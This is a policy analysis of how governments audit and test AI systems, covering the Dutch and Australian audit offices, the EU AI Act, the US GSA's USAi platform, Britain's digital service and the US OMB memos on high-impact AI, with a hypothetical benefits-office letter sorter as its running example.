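In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms with real consequences for citizens or businesses against basic requirements it had published the year before. The requirements cover responsibility for the algorithm, the quality of the model and its data, privacy, ordinary computer controls such as who can log in, and ethics. Three algorithms met all the requirements. The six that did not included the system that the police used to predict where crime would happen. The problems included poor control over performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

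We can't use nine hand-picked algorithms to estimate what share of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. But they show that an office can run an important system for years without meeting basic requirements, and that an auditor with access can discover it.

In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), the Australian National Audit Office judged the tax office's arrangements for AI only partly effective. For about three quarters of the AI models in service, staff had not completed the data ethics assessments that the tax office's own rules required. The tax office is large and technically able, so a shortage of experts is a weak explanation.

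Audit offices are a limited substitute for evaluators, partly because they are slow. At nine algorithms a year, the Dutch auditors would need 48 years to get through the 433 systems they counted. Audit offices also report to parliament and can't order a government office to switch anything off. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, notes more generally that audits produce information that somebody else has to act on.

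Audit offices do well in this comparison, which also weakens the case against in-house staff. Their auditors are public employees with access, some technical skill and protection from the people they check. Their success suggests that a state gains from having such people, even if they work outside the ministries.

### What the EU asks of a public body

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes much of this paperwork a legal duty. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including judging whether people are eligible for public benefits. The company that develops and sells such a system, the "provider", must test it, document it and manage its risks. For most uses on the list, the provider certifies its own compliance, and no outside body checks the system before it goes on sale.

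A public body that uses the system is a "deployer". It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. It must also register its use in an EU database. Before first using the system, it must write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes who might suffer harm, how humans will oversee the system and how people can complain, and send the results to the national regulator. In similar cases, it may reuse an assessment that the provider has done.

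These duties would improve on what many offices do now. But the Act does not require a benefits office to test the sorter on its own letters before launch, and a conscientious official could complete every step using the provider's figures. Epic's hospital customers were in much the same position with the sepsis model until the University of Michigan ran its own test.

The letter sorter might not count as high-risk. The Act exempts a listed system that performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment, unless it profiles individuals. The provider first decides whether the exemption applies and must document that decision. A vendor could argue that sorting letters is clerical work, though a claimant might disagree if their eviction notice went unread for three weeks.

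The duties for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. The Act as passed gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into compliance, so an office that bought its sorter in 2025 could use it for five years with the old paperwork.

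The EU AI Act's system of self-assessment still depends on some public employees who can test AI. The Act requires member states to give their regulators permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI. If a body that protects fundamental rights cannot tell from the documents whether a high-risk system broke the law, it can ask the regulator to organise a test.

### Auditors whom the developer hires

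The United States has turned to private auditors for the largest developers. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The accord had no dates at first, but the companies and the administration agreed on some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Neither the accord nor the December agreement sets a date by which the auditors must finish.

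Opinions of the Accord differ roughly according to what people compare it with. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is progress compared with having no outside auditor, but a buyer who hopes to rely on the audit has to ask who pays for it, who sets its scope and who can read it.

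The auditor's client is the company it audits. Accountants are in the same position, but they work under rules about qualifications and conflicts of interest that took decades to develop. The Accord has no such rules, as Avani Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. It does not define who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour, and a firm could assess controls that it had helped to design.

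Scope is even easier to misjudge, because an honest audit can still be narrow. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a limited scope, tests what it covers and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as approval of the whole system. A benefits office might see "independently audited" in a sales brochure and never learn that the auditor checked only the company's defences against cyberattacks.

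The Accord makes the independent board committee responsible for overseeing the auditor's findings and the company's response. None of the five dated commitments obliges a company to publish the auditor's report or show it to the agencies that buy its models. A government can require a copy in its contract, though its lawyers may overlook this option.

Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments. Three days after Desai's piece, Federal News Network published another auditor's call for rules, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Both auditors have a commercial interest in such rules. Strict entry requirements would protect established firms from cheaper rivals, and the second piece openly says that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Still, the gaps Desai describes are real, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to buy a cheap,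 narrow audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Auditors are scarce too. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits of AI developers, but Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law describes does not exist yet. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The shortage of auditors weakens the argument that governments should hire them because experts are scarce, since audit firms recruit from the same small pool. A firm can spread one expert over many clients, which a single benefits office can't do, but a team shared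 between government offices could do that too.

Some of the new audits may be good. Desai mentions one that the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a certification body, offer jointly. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents, and repeats the tests every quarter. Quarterly tests would meet the duty to retest better than most government practice does.

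An audit under the Accord would assess whether a developer's safeguards against serious risks work as the developer describes. Even an excellent audit would not show how well the letter sorter works, because, like a system card, it would leave out the scanner, the contractor's instructions, the office's queue and the letters the benefits office receives. The contractor who built the sorter probably hasn't signed the Accord either.

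### When no civil servant can repeat the test

The benefits office could use all of these instruments properly and still know very little about its sorter. It could fill in the questionnaire honestly, find a professor to read the documents, publish a clear record and buy from a contractor whose model developer had passed an audit. If the contractor then claimed 95 per cent accuracy, everyone involved could repeat the figure in good faith. They would discover the 88 per cent only by running the 400 letters through the sorter.

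The office could pay a firm to run the tests. This is the strongest argument against in-house evaluators, because the government would be the client, set the scope and own the report. It could work well for a single decision, such as whether to buy the sorter, but it would save less labour than it seems to. Two caseworkers would still have to score the 400 letters to give the firm a comparison for the sorter, which would take each of them about 33 hours at five minutes a letter. Someone in the office would have to notice if the firm's sample left out the faxes. The firm would also have to return after every update, since an update might move the Somali letters to the bottom of the pile, and its contract might have ended by then.

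An office that depends on outside testers still needs someone who can specify a test, read the result critically and run a small weekly batch of tests to catch unannounced changes. This requires much less than a full laboratory. When users can't see a tool's errors, the self-assessment form and the public register mainly help the tester, because they show which systems exist and which ones officials were worried about.

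The strongest of the four claims against in-house staff is that good testers are scarce. If they are, it makes sense for many offices to share them, but not for a government to employ none. Vendors do know their models best, but they don't run the office's scanner or its three-week queue. Outside auditors can be worth hiring when the government sets the terms, and setting them takes some knowledge of testing. Publicity helped the Dutch students, but only after eleven years.

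## Central digital agencies

Benefits offices that each need a little expert testing can share experts. The simplest arrangement is for a central digital agency to employ them and let every office use their results.

One argument for central evaluation is that it avoids duplicate work. More than 25 agencies were using USAi, GSA's shared platform, by June 2026, and it offered 27 models late that year. If 25 agencies each ran the same general checks on every model, they would run them 675 times. A central team would run them 27 times, and would avoid similar duplication with each new generation of models.

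Pooling testers in a central team probably makes them better at the work too. A tester in a small office who sees one tool a year may never learn that scanners drop pages, or that an update can make a system worse in one language even as its average performance improves. A central team that finds these faults in one office can look for them in the next, and it has enough work for a full-time statistician. Its staff have no stake in an office's launch date. Vendors will also find it harder to ignore questions from the body that negotiates for the whole government than from a single benefits office.

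A common testing standard also helps. If every office scores its tests differently, nobody can compare 90 per cent in one office with 88 per cent in another, and the next office to buy a sorter has to start again. Sharing test results can help too. Any German authority can use the rankings from the federal printing company's comparison of 39 models to draw up a shortlist.

All this assumes that the central agency tests AI systems, which it may not do. For the letter sorter, it could run the test on the 400 letters itself, write a guide to running the test, withhold money or permission until it had seen the results, or simply encourage offices to buy sorters. Most such agencies do several of these things at once, and their names don't reliably show which.

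### How USAi works

USAi grew out of GSAi, a chatbot that GSA gave its own staff in March 2025. That August, GSA opened a version to the rest of the government. According to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, GSA planned for agencies to try several vendors' models in one place and then buy the one they liked through the normal federal marketplace.

The platform has three parts. Employees type questions into a chatbot and can choose which model answers. Programmers use the API, a connection through which an agency's own software sends text to a model and gets the reply. Administrators use the console to manage accounts, track costs and compare models. The benefits office would build its letter sorter on the API. Its software would send each scanned letter with the instruction about eviction dates, read the score in the reply and place the letter in the queue.

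USAi's *API Documentation* lists ten models each from OpenAI and Anthropic, three each from Google and xAI, and one from Meta. The list includes Anthropic even though the administration had earlier ordered agencies to stop using the company's software.

GSA runs three checks before it lists a model. One looks for unsafe output such as hate speech, another scores the model's answers to questions, and the third is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. An official told FedScoop that GSA acts as a "curator of sorts" and that the staff who review the safety results belong to USAi.

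Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained in *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025) that the console records performance, safety and bias for several vendors' models. Agencies can then run standard sets of tests, compare two models' answers side by side and export the results for an internal review or an outside audit. According to USAi's *Console*, agencies also get the USAi team's tests and benchmarks and can build custom ones.

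David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said in FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) that USAi shows users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores. He called the scores a foundation or baseline and said users have an obligation to vet what the market offers. Presenting them as a baseline is sensible because, as the 53-model study of benchmarks found, a bias score can mostly reflect general reasoning ability. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a sorter will treat Somali letters fairly.

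Much of the console's data is about use rather than quality. It collects telemetry, an automatic record of which models people use, how often and for what kind of task. In FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025), Whitman writes that this helps agencies work out when paying per user becomes cheaper than paying for the amount of text they process. (The technology seller CDW publishes FedTech.) An agency could learn from its telemetry that the sorter had handled 20,000 letters last month at a low price, without knowing how many eviction notices it had missed.

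MeriTalk (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to bring in many more by the end of the year. The platform was free until the start of September, when GSA began charging a platform fee and passing on usage costs, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026).

USAi's purpose has changed. In 2025 Whitman did not expect agencies to use the platform in the long term, because the market might take over. By October 2026 GSA was charging for it and speaking of broader "operational use". Light checks may be enough while agencies are only trying out models, but they are not enough once a benefits office uses the same platform to sort its mail.

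### What "turning the key" leaves to the office

In October 2026, Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, made the case for agencies paying for USAi. He said that GSA does "most of the boring work", meaning acquisition and testing, so that agency teams "can just rapidly turn the key" (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*). He was comparing USAi with the earlier practice, in which each agency spent months on its own security approval and then ran a separate pilot, often to solve a problem that another agency had already solved. GSA does remove a lot of that duplication.

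Under USAi's API documentation, a team building its own application is "fully responsible for security and safety". The chatbot comes with built-in safeguards, but the API mostly does not. For models from OpenAI and xAI, GSA switches on a content filter from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. For models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, it adds nothing to the model developer's own protections. Two benefits offices with otherwise identical sorters could therefore have different safeguards if they chose different models.

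The rest of the advice to programmers covers much of what technical scrutiny requires, including new tests after every change, human reviewers with the authority to reject an output, and a quick way to switch the AI off. Teams also need separate official authorisation before launch, because API access does not count as authorisation.

The pitch and the documentation can both be accurate, because GSA tests the model and leaves the office to test the system and its use. But the official who signs off on the letter sorter may have heard the pitch at a conference and not read the documentation. That official could honestly believe that GSA has done the testing, when nobody has run a letter through the scanner.

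USAi would make the office's own test easier. Its API accepts three requests a second, so the office could run the 400 letters in a little over two minutes. The office could also compare how well the models sort the letters without setting up accounts with five companies. It would still need the caseworkers' answer key and someone to check the sample.

Of the five conditions for technical scrutiny, USAi does best on skill. GSA can recruit specialists whom a small agency would not have enough work for. Since March 2026 it has also had help from CAISI, the US centre that tests advanced models, under an agreement described in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The agreement covers general tests and also performance in users' real workflows, where USAi most needs help.

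Access is much weaker because each agency gets its own copy of the platform, and Shive told FedScoop that GSA deliberately cannot see the telemetry of another agency's users. In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026), Whitman said that GSA works with more general information, such as which agencies use the tools, for what purposes and with how many users. This is a reasonable way to protect claimants' medical details, but it also means that the central experts would not notice if the Somali letters started dropping to the bottom of the queue.

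GSA does not build the models it compares, so it has no product to defend. But it does want agencies to use AI. The headline on USAi's front page is *Accelerating trusted SI adoption across government* (SI is the administration's new term for AI), and GSA's launch announcement presented the platform as a way to adopt AI at scale. Fees add to the pressure, since GSA now needs paying customers. There is no sign that any of this has softened a test result, but the staff who decide whether to offer a borderline model work for a service that benefits from offering more models.

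Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, shows why published results would help. USAi launched without it, shortly after it had produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler content, and by late 2026 the platform offered three Grok models. The newer versions may be better, but an agency would need GSA's test results for both the old and new models to know. In February 2026 Whitman promised a public report on USAi's first six months and a board of participating agencies to advise on the platform. He told Nextgov/FCW that "we owe the public some transparency" about whether USAi is successful. A report on who uses the platform would be less useful to a benefits office than the test results.

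GSA can leave a model off the list or remove it, and it promises to notify users when it removes one. Removal would affect every agency using the model, including those for which it worked well. GSA has no such control over individual uses, and according to FedTech, USAi adds no governance requirements beyond those built into the models. The documentation recommends testing again after changes but leaves each team to do it.

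GSA is much stricter about its own AI. For a high-impact use, such as face matching in Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, Whitman's plan requires an impact statement, an independent evaluation plan and results from tests in real conditions before launch. Staff must then monitor the system and register it again every year. GSA therefore knows what a proper test involves, but the agencies that use its platform follow their own departments' rules. Even inside GSA, review is not fully independent, because Whitman speaks publicly for USAi and also co-chairs the board that approves the agency's high-impact uses.

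### The end of 18F

A central team can also be shut down. In March 2025, GSA closed its software consultancy, 18F, which it had classed as "non-critical". About 90 people lost their jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025).

18F did not specialise in testing AI, but it was the kind of team that supporters of central capacity want. Its engineers and designers were public employees who worked for whichever agency needed them. On its website, 18F told potential customers that "as federal employees, we don't have conflicts of interest". In ten years it completed 455 projects for 34 agencies and several other federal bodies, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). One of these projects was Direct File, which let people file their taxes with the Internal Revenue Service for free.

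18F's record was mixed. In its early years, inspectors found that it broke federal regulations and GSA's own procedures, and that it cost GSA more than it earned in fees from other agencies. In 2023 GSA's inspector general found that 18F had lied to agencies about Login.gov, which had never met the federal standard for verifying users' identities. Agencies had relied on a central body's claims about its own service, much as they might rely on a vendor's, and it took an inspector with no part in the service to correct them. Federal News Network judged that 18F had won back some of its customers' trust by 2025.

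The email did not mention the audits. Thomas Shedd, who ran GSA's technology arm, wrote that the decision came with explicit direction from the top of the administration and GSA, and cited an order to cut "non-essential consulting". Weeks earlier, Elon Musk, then an adviser to the president, had announced that 18F was "deleted" and shared a post that called it a "far left government computer office". Politics and budget cutting are hard to separate here, but poor-quality work was clearly not the official reason.

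18F had little legal protection. FedScoop reported that Shedd planned to halve the technology arm and continue only work that statute or policy required, that the administration considered critical and that GSA's leaders had made a priority. Under such a rule, an AI evaluation unit would fare badly unless the law required it to test certain systems, which would at least give it a case for continuing. Former employees told FedScoop that several projects, including work on passport processing, faced an uncertain future after 18F closed. Closing an evaluation team would similarly leave systems in daily use with nobody to test them after their next update.

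Having many customers did not protect 18F, and a single email ended its technical help to 34 agencies. If those agencies had employed their own engineers, removing that help would have taken 34 separate cuts, and some agencies would have resisted. The closure doesn't show that central teams are more fragile than departmental ones, because the administration was cutting staff across the government at the time.

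Fees are not a reliable way to fund evaluators. 18F's fees did not cover its costs, and USAi now depends on fees too. The office that most needs its AI tested may have the least money to spare, and a team that depends on repeat business has a reason not to tell customers that their projects are bad. A fixed budget removes that incentive but makes the team easier to cut. Parliament or Congress could require testing by law and fund it separately, which would help with both problems, though lawmakers could later reverse this.

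A central team that tested individual uses would not need to be large. If each of the 445 high-impact uses in the American inventory took one evaluator two weeks a year, the work would total 890 weeks, or about 20 full-time evaluators at 45 working weeks each. Two weeks may be too little for a complicated system, and agencies probably leave some uses out of the inventory, but even a team three times that size would be smaller than 18F was. Its main difficulty would be gaining access to 445 offices, each with its own data rules and caseworkers who are too busy to write answer keys.

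### Britain's merged Government Digital Service

Britain has tried to strengthen its centre by bringing together bodies that worked on AI separately. Global Government Forum's *AI in government* (2024), based on interviews with senior digital officials, describes four bodies that had separate responsibilities for AI until July 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) handled AI policy. The Government Digital Service built common digital products. The Central Digital and Data Office led the digital profession and government's own use of AI, and the Incubator for AI (i.AI) developed new tools. Officials who worked on AI may have found this division clear, but others did not, and one interviewee complained of so many voices "not quite saying the same thing".

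The new Labour government moved the last three bodies into DSIT in the summer of 2024 and merged them into a new Government Digital Service in January 2025. Two months later, the Committee of Public Accounts, a group of MPs that examines public spending, welcomed the merger in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) but doubted that it would be enough.

Some of the committee's doubts were about staffing. It found that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Civil service pay was uncompetitive, and MPs had heard plans to fix the skills gap before. This weakens the argument that a central agency can pool scarce experts, because it first has to hire them. But when experts are this hard to hire, it makes even less sense to spread them across dozens of small offices.

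Of the 72 highest-risk old computer systems in government, 21 still had no money for repairs. A central team that tested only the AI model would miss the faults that these systems introduce.

The committee also found that DSIT had no systematic way to gather what departments learned from their AI pilots and pass it on. In a 2024 survey by the National Audit Office, 70 per cent of government bodies were piloting or planning to use AI. A department might spend six months finding out that a summarising tool omits dates, and another department could buy the same tool a week later. Collecting such results is one of the cheapest things a central agency can do, and it requires no authority over departments. DSIT had promised to pilot an online hub for good practice.

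MPs were "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over the rest of the public sector. Interviews in the 2024 study suggest that it may lack leverage because the top official in each department answers to Parliament for that department's work and has little reason to wait for advice from another department. One digital leader did not "want to sit around waiting" for the central office to say what to do. The chief technology officers of the large departments met with the central office, then met again without it.

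Since the merger, the centre's work on testing has mainly been giving advice. Boban's testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, sets out 21 qualities that testers should consider, from fairness and security to whether a system works with older browsers. It separates testing the whole system from evaluating the model inside it, which USAi's standard checks do not do. A team at the benefits office that followed the framework carefully would probably catch the scanner fault.

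But the team could also choose not to follow the framework, which is "not a checklist or a rigid standard" and which departments may adapt to their own needs. It offers a minimum baseline for systems that affect the public, but leaves the decision to launch to each department's senior officials and governance boards. If the board of the benefits office approved the sorter on the basis of a staff survey, the Government Digital Service would have no obvious way to find out or to stop it.

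Disclosure has improved since January 2025, when the committee counted only 33 published transparency records, to the 125 that the OECD found later.

Britain could use its digital spending controls to turn central advice into approval. Under these controls, departments need central permission for some of their technology projects. DSIT told MPs that it would tighten the controls for high-risk AI, and the committee asked for an explanation of how this would make AI safer. If the centre refused money until it had seen the results of a local test, it would gain some of the power over individual uses that GSA lacks. However, spending controls work best on large new purchases. They would catch a contract for a national letter-sorting system more easily than a "sort by priority" button that arrives in a free update. They also apply only when a department asks for money, so they may miss a change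 the vendor makes to the model a year later.

### When the builder is also the judge

The merger created another problem. i.AI builds tools for civil servants, including ones for taking minutes and for analysing public responses to government consultations, and it now belongs to the organisation that publishes the testing framework. A department that wants to know whether the consultation tool works may end up asking the people who built it or their colleagues.

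The Government Digital Service developed GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot to answer questions from the public on the main government website. According to the 2024 study, the agency's data scientists and user researchers wrote publicly that the answers were not accurate enough for the site, which delayed the launch. They also found that some users underestimated the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A vendor would probably not have disclosed either finding.

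This is good evidence that builders can judge their own work honestly, at least in some conditions. The Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK, so wrong answers would have damaged its own reputation. The incentive to be honest is weaker when i.AI hands a tool to another department. If the consultation tool overlooks a type of objection, the department that ran the consultation may never find out, and it will take most of the blame if the error is discovered. The Login.gov case shows that a public provider can also mislead its customers for years.

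The government could keep the advantages of the merger without relying on the builders' integrity. Evaluators could report to someone other than the head of i.AI. A department could test i.AI's tools on its own consultation replies, using an answer key that i.AI has never seen. The Government Digital Service could publish its results for every tool it offers, including those it abandons, as it did for GOV.UK Chat. None of this requires a new organisation, but evaluators might still be reluctant to fail a colleague's project.

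The same study gives the best argument against giving the centre more power to block projects. It found that British officials focused too much on the risks of AI and too little on adopting it. At the time, 87 government bodies together had only 74 AI tools in service. One interviewee thought that civil servants "can be rather obsessed with risk". A central approver with a long queue could easily make this worse, and departments would have a reason to avoid labelling their projects high-risk. But the study's criticism is of caution in general, and a two-week evaluation of the benefits office's sorter by an outsider before launch would cause little delay.

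To address the centre's weakness, the committee recommended that the Cabinet Office consider placing a senior Government Digital Service officer in the management of each department and its agencies. This officer would see the letters, know the caseworkers and hear about the launch in advance. They would also meet every week with the colleagues who had promised the minister a March launch, which could make it harder to object.

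## Chief AI officers in departments

Since 2024 every US federal agency has had to name a chief AI officer, who works for the agency rather than for a central body. British MPs wanted a similar senior officer in each department. Evaluators who work under such an officer start with advantages that a central team would need years to negotiate.

A benefits department's staff know its work, and last year's letters are on its servers, so testers can start without a data-sharing agreement. Its managers can also stop a single use the same day, which GSA can't do through USAi. The biggest departments have enough work for a permanent team. Veterans Affairs would need about ten full-time evaluators to spend two weeks a year on each of its 215 high-impact uses.

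This is a strong case for testing inside the department, but a weaker one for giving the job to the chief AI officer, because the officer has other duties.

### The rules of 2024 and 2025

The Biden administration created the present arrangement in March 2024 with OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo usually called M-24-10. The head of each agency had 60 days to designate a chief AI officer, and could choose an existing official, such as the chief information officer, who had significant expertise in AI. The memo listed 21 duties for the officer, including advocating the benefits of AI within the agency and to the public, assessing AI's risks, and making sure the agency used no AI that broke the rules.

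In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced that memo with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). Agency heads still appoint the chief AI officer on much the same terms, and could keep the one they had. The new memo merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact AI", and kept most of the old safeguards.

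Suppose the benefits office belongs to a federal department and its sorter counts as high-impact. Before launch, the office must test the sorter in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. If the vendor won't give access to the model, the office can send letters to the service and study the scores, or give the vendor a set of letters and ask for the results. The memo allows either method, although in the second the vendor runs the test and could tune the product to those letters.

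The office also writes an impact assessment covering what the sorter is for, how its benefits compare with the existing process, whether the data are good enough, whom it might harm, what it costs and when the office will reassess it. An independent reviewer notes any concerns about the assessment, and an official reads them before signing a statement accepting the risk. Once the sorter is running, the office has to monitor it, train the staff who use it, keep a human overseeing it, let claimants appeal to a person and give users and the public a way to comment. The sorter must also have a fail-safe where practicable.

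The independent reviewer must work for the agency and must not have taken part in developing the system. This excludes few people when the agency has bought the product, since the vendor did most of the development. Read literally, the rule allows the manager who asked for the sorter to review it. The reviewer examines the assessment and does not have to test the sorter on any letters. Canada's peer reviewers also work from documents, but the Canadian guide at least recommends people from outside the department.

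The memo also encourages agencies to let the official who is responsible for a programme's results accept its risks. For the sorter, that official would probably be the head of the benefits office, who wants the queue to shrink.

The 2025 memo gives agencies more freedom than its predecessor in several places that matter for testing.

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | The chief AI officer, an oversight board or an office that already does testing | Anyone in the agency who took no part in development |
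| Retesting | In real conditions, at least once a year and after significant changes | On the agency's own schedule and after significant changes |
| Gaps between groups | A real-world test for significant gaps, if the AI affects people's rights | A written account of possible effects on civil rights |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |

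Under the 2024 rules, if the sorter affected people's rights, the office would have had to check whether it handled Somali letters differently from others. Now the office could write a paragraph about language instead, although a careful office would still run the test.

Both memos also let the chief AI officer waive any of the practices for a particular use. The officer must explain in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, why following the practice would increase the overall risk to people or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency has to publish a summary. The two memos word the waiver standard identically, although Langevin (2026) calls the 2025 version broader in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis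 for the Federation of American Scientists. The exemption for pilots, which Langevin also discusses, is a much bigger change, because an agency can use it without claiming any impediment.

### Who decides what is high-impact

An office has to do this work only if its use of AI counts as high-impact. OMB presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. They include handling applications for critical benefits, detecting benefit fraud, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and hiring federal staff. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition notifies the chief AI officer in writing, and the officer can overturn that judgement.

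Most disputes are about the words "principal basis". The benefits office could argue that its sorter only prepares work for a caseworker, even if eviction notices go unread for weeks. A vendor might make the same argument under the EU's AI Act. Elsewhere in the memo, OMB recognises this kind of harm by listing AI that silently fails to act as a source of risk, but its definition of high-impact does not include that passage.

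The refugee office in the Department of Health and Human Services receives hundreds of forms a day that raise concerns about children it has released from its care, and it has too few staff to read them promptly. In 2024 the department listed an AI tool that would review the forms and recommend which to handle first, and labelled it safety-impacting. The 2025 inventory has a very similar tool under another name, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. The new entry describes extracting data and checking whether forms are complete but does not mention ranking them, and the department decided that the tool was not high-impact. That may be right if the tool no longer ranks the forms. If it still does, the memo no longer requires anyone to test a tool that recommends which reports about children's safety to handle first.

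The department labelled only two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, compared with 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs. Hospitals and refugee services do different work, but that alone doesn't easily explain so wide a gap. Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory listed 51 high-impact uses and another 46 that OMB presumed to be high-impact but the department decided were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, the department reasoned that the tool only supported a decision. One of the 46, built by Palantir, helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department explained that the tool's output was limited to addresses in a standard format.

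In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, extended this reasoning to the whole government, advising that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). It argued that an AI's output is usually not the principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the data, examines the reasoning and adopts the result. Its chief information officer said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Some probably had, and a tool that drafts job advertisements doesn't need an appeals process. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that a summary or recommendation about a candidate will logically strongly influence who gets the job.

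The personnel office's argument also depends on an official having enough time to do the independent review. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, who said that government no longer has the resources to keep a person in the loop. Rojas still wants AI agents to have minimal privileges and would let them run alone only on closely monitored networks. A department could avoid testing a tool because a person checks its output, then lose that person in the next round of cuts. The tool's label would stay the same unless someone remembered to revisit it.

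In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, the agency's internal watchdog, reported that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact AI uses and had not convened its AI governance board. Its inventory also omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, for which it had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Detecting fraudulent use of government services is on OMB's list, so the managers at least had to explain their position in writing. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

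### The deadline of April 2026

The 2025 memo gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to document the required practices for every high-impact use. They had to stop using any AI that fell short. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Veterans Affairs, which had the most to do, filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including AI that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four more uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, so the rules no longer applied to them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards, and listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

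Other agencies changed labels, including the Energy Department, which relabeled Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at one of its laboratories from high-impact to not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system, while its one deployed high-impact use still fell short of the requirements. These changes may well be correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is seldom the principal basis for a decision. But the label should depend on what the laboratory's staff do with Copilot, and agencies should explain any label they change just before a deadline.

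NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards in place, but its own inventory listed the independent review as unfinished and a way to monitor the system as still in development. At the State Department, two high-impact uses had no information about how people could appeal.

FedScoop found very few waivers. One covered a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the tool's independent review, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact, so no review was required. This unnecessary waiver is not a sign of abuse. The small number of waivers is hard to interpret, however, because an agency that can relabel a use or call it a pilot rarely needs one.

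The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected the shutdown as an excuse because officials had known the deadline for a year. They had known most of the requirements even longer, since the 2024 memo set similar ones with a deadline of 1 December 2024.

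Homeland Security's silence mattered most because its officers had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records, since May 2025. Eight months later, the January inventory showed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not completed the app's impact assessment or a monitoring plan. The app also had no fail-safe and no way for people to appeal.

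### What happened by July

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months late, and generally filled in the safeguards for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Under OMB's rules, the department should have stopped any use that was not compliant on 3 April. It is unclear whether it stopped any between then and July.

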